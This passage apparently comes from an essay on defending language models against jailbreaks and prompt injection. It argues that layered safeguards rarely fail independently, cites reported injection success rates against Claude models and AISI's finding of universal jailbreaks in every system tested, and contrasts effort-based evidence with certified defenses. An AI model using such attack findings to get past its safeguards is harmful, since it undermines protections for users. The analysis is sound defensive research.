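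The most persuasive reply is that an edit does not have to stop every attack on its own. If an edit and an output filter each miss 5% of attacks independently, together they miss 0.25%. Without independence, the combined miss rate could be as high as 5%, and an attacker has good reason to look for prompts that defeat both. VentureBeat reports a test in which extra safeguards reduced the success of 200 prompt-injection attempts on Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface, from 78.6% to 57.1%. This gain is far smaller than independent layers with low miss rates would give.

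Layered safeguards can still make attacks much harder. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute says it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. However, finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time on one model as on another released six months earlier. Newer models have also improved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were independent samples, the success rate for attacks of that kind would be below 2.3% with 95% confidence.

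Results like these support claims about how much effort an attack takes, such as *this team needed so many hours to break the system*. A claim about every prompt needs at least one layer of defense that guarantees it. The domain certificate of Emde and colleagues provides such a guarantee for particular responses, and random masking provides one for replacements of a couple of tokens. Adding a chance-constrained edit to either defense may reduce harm in ordinary use, but the worst-case guarantee would come entirely from the original defense.
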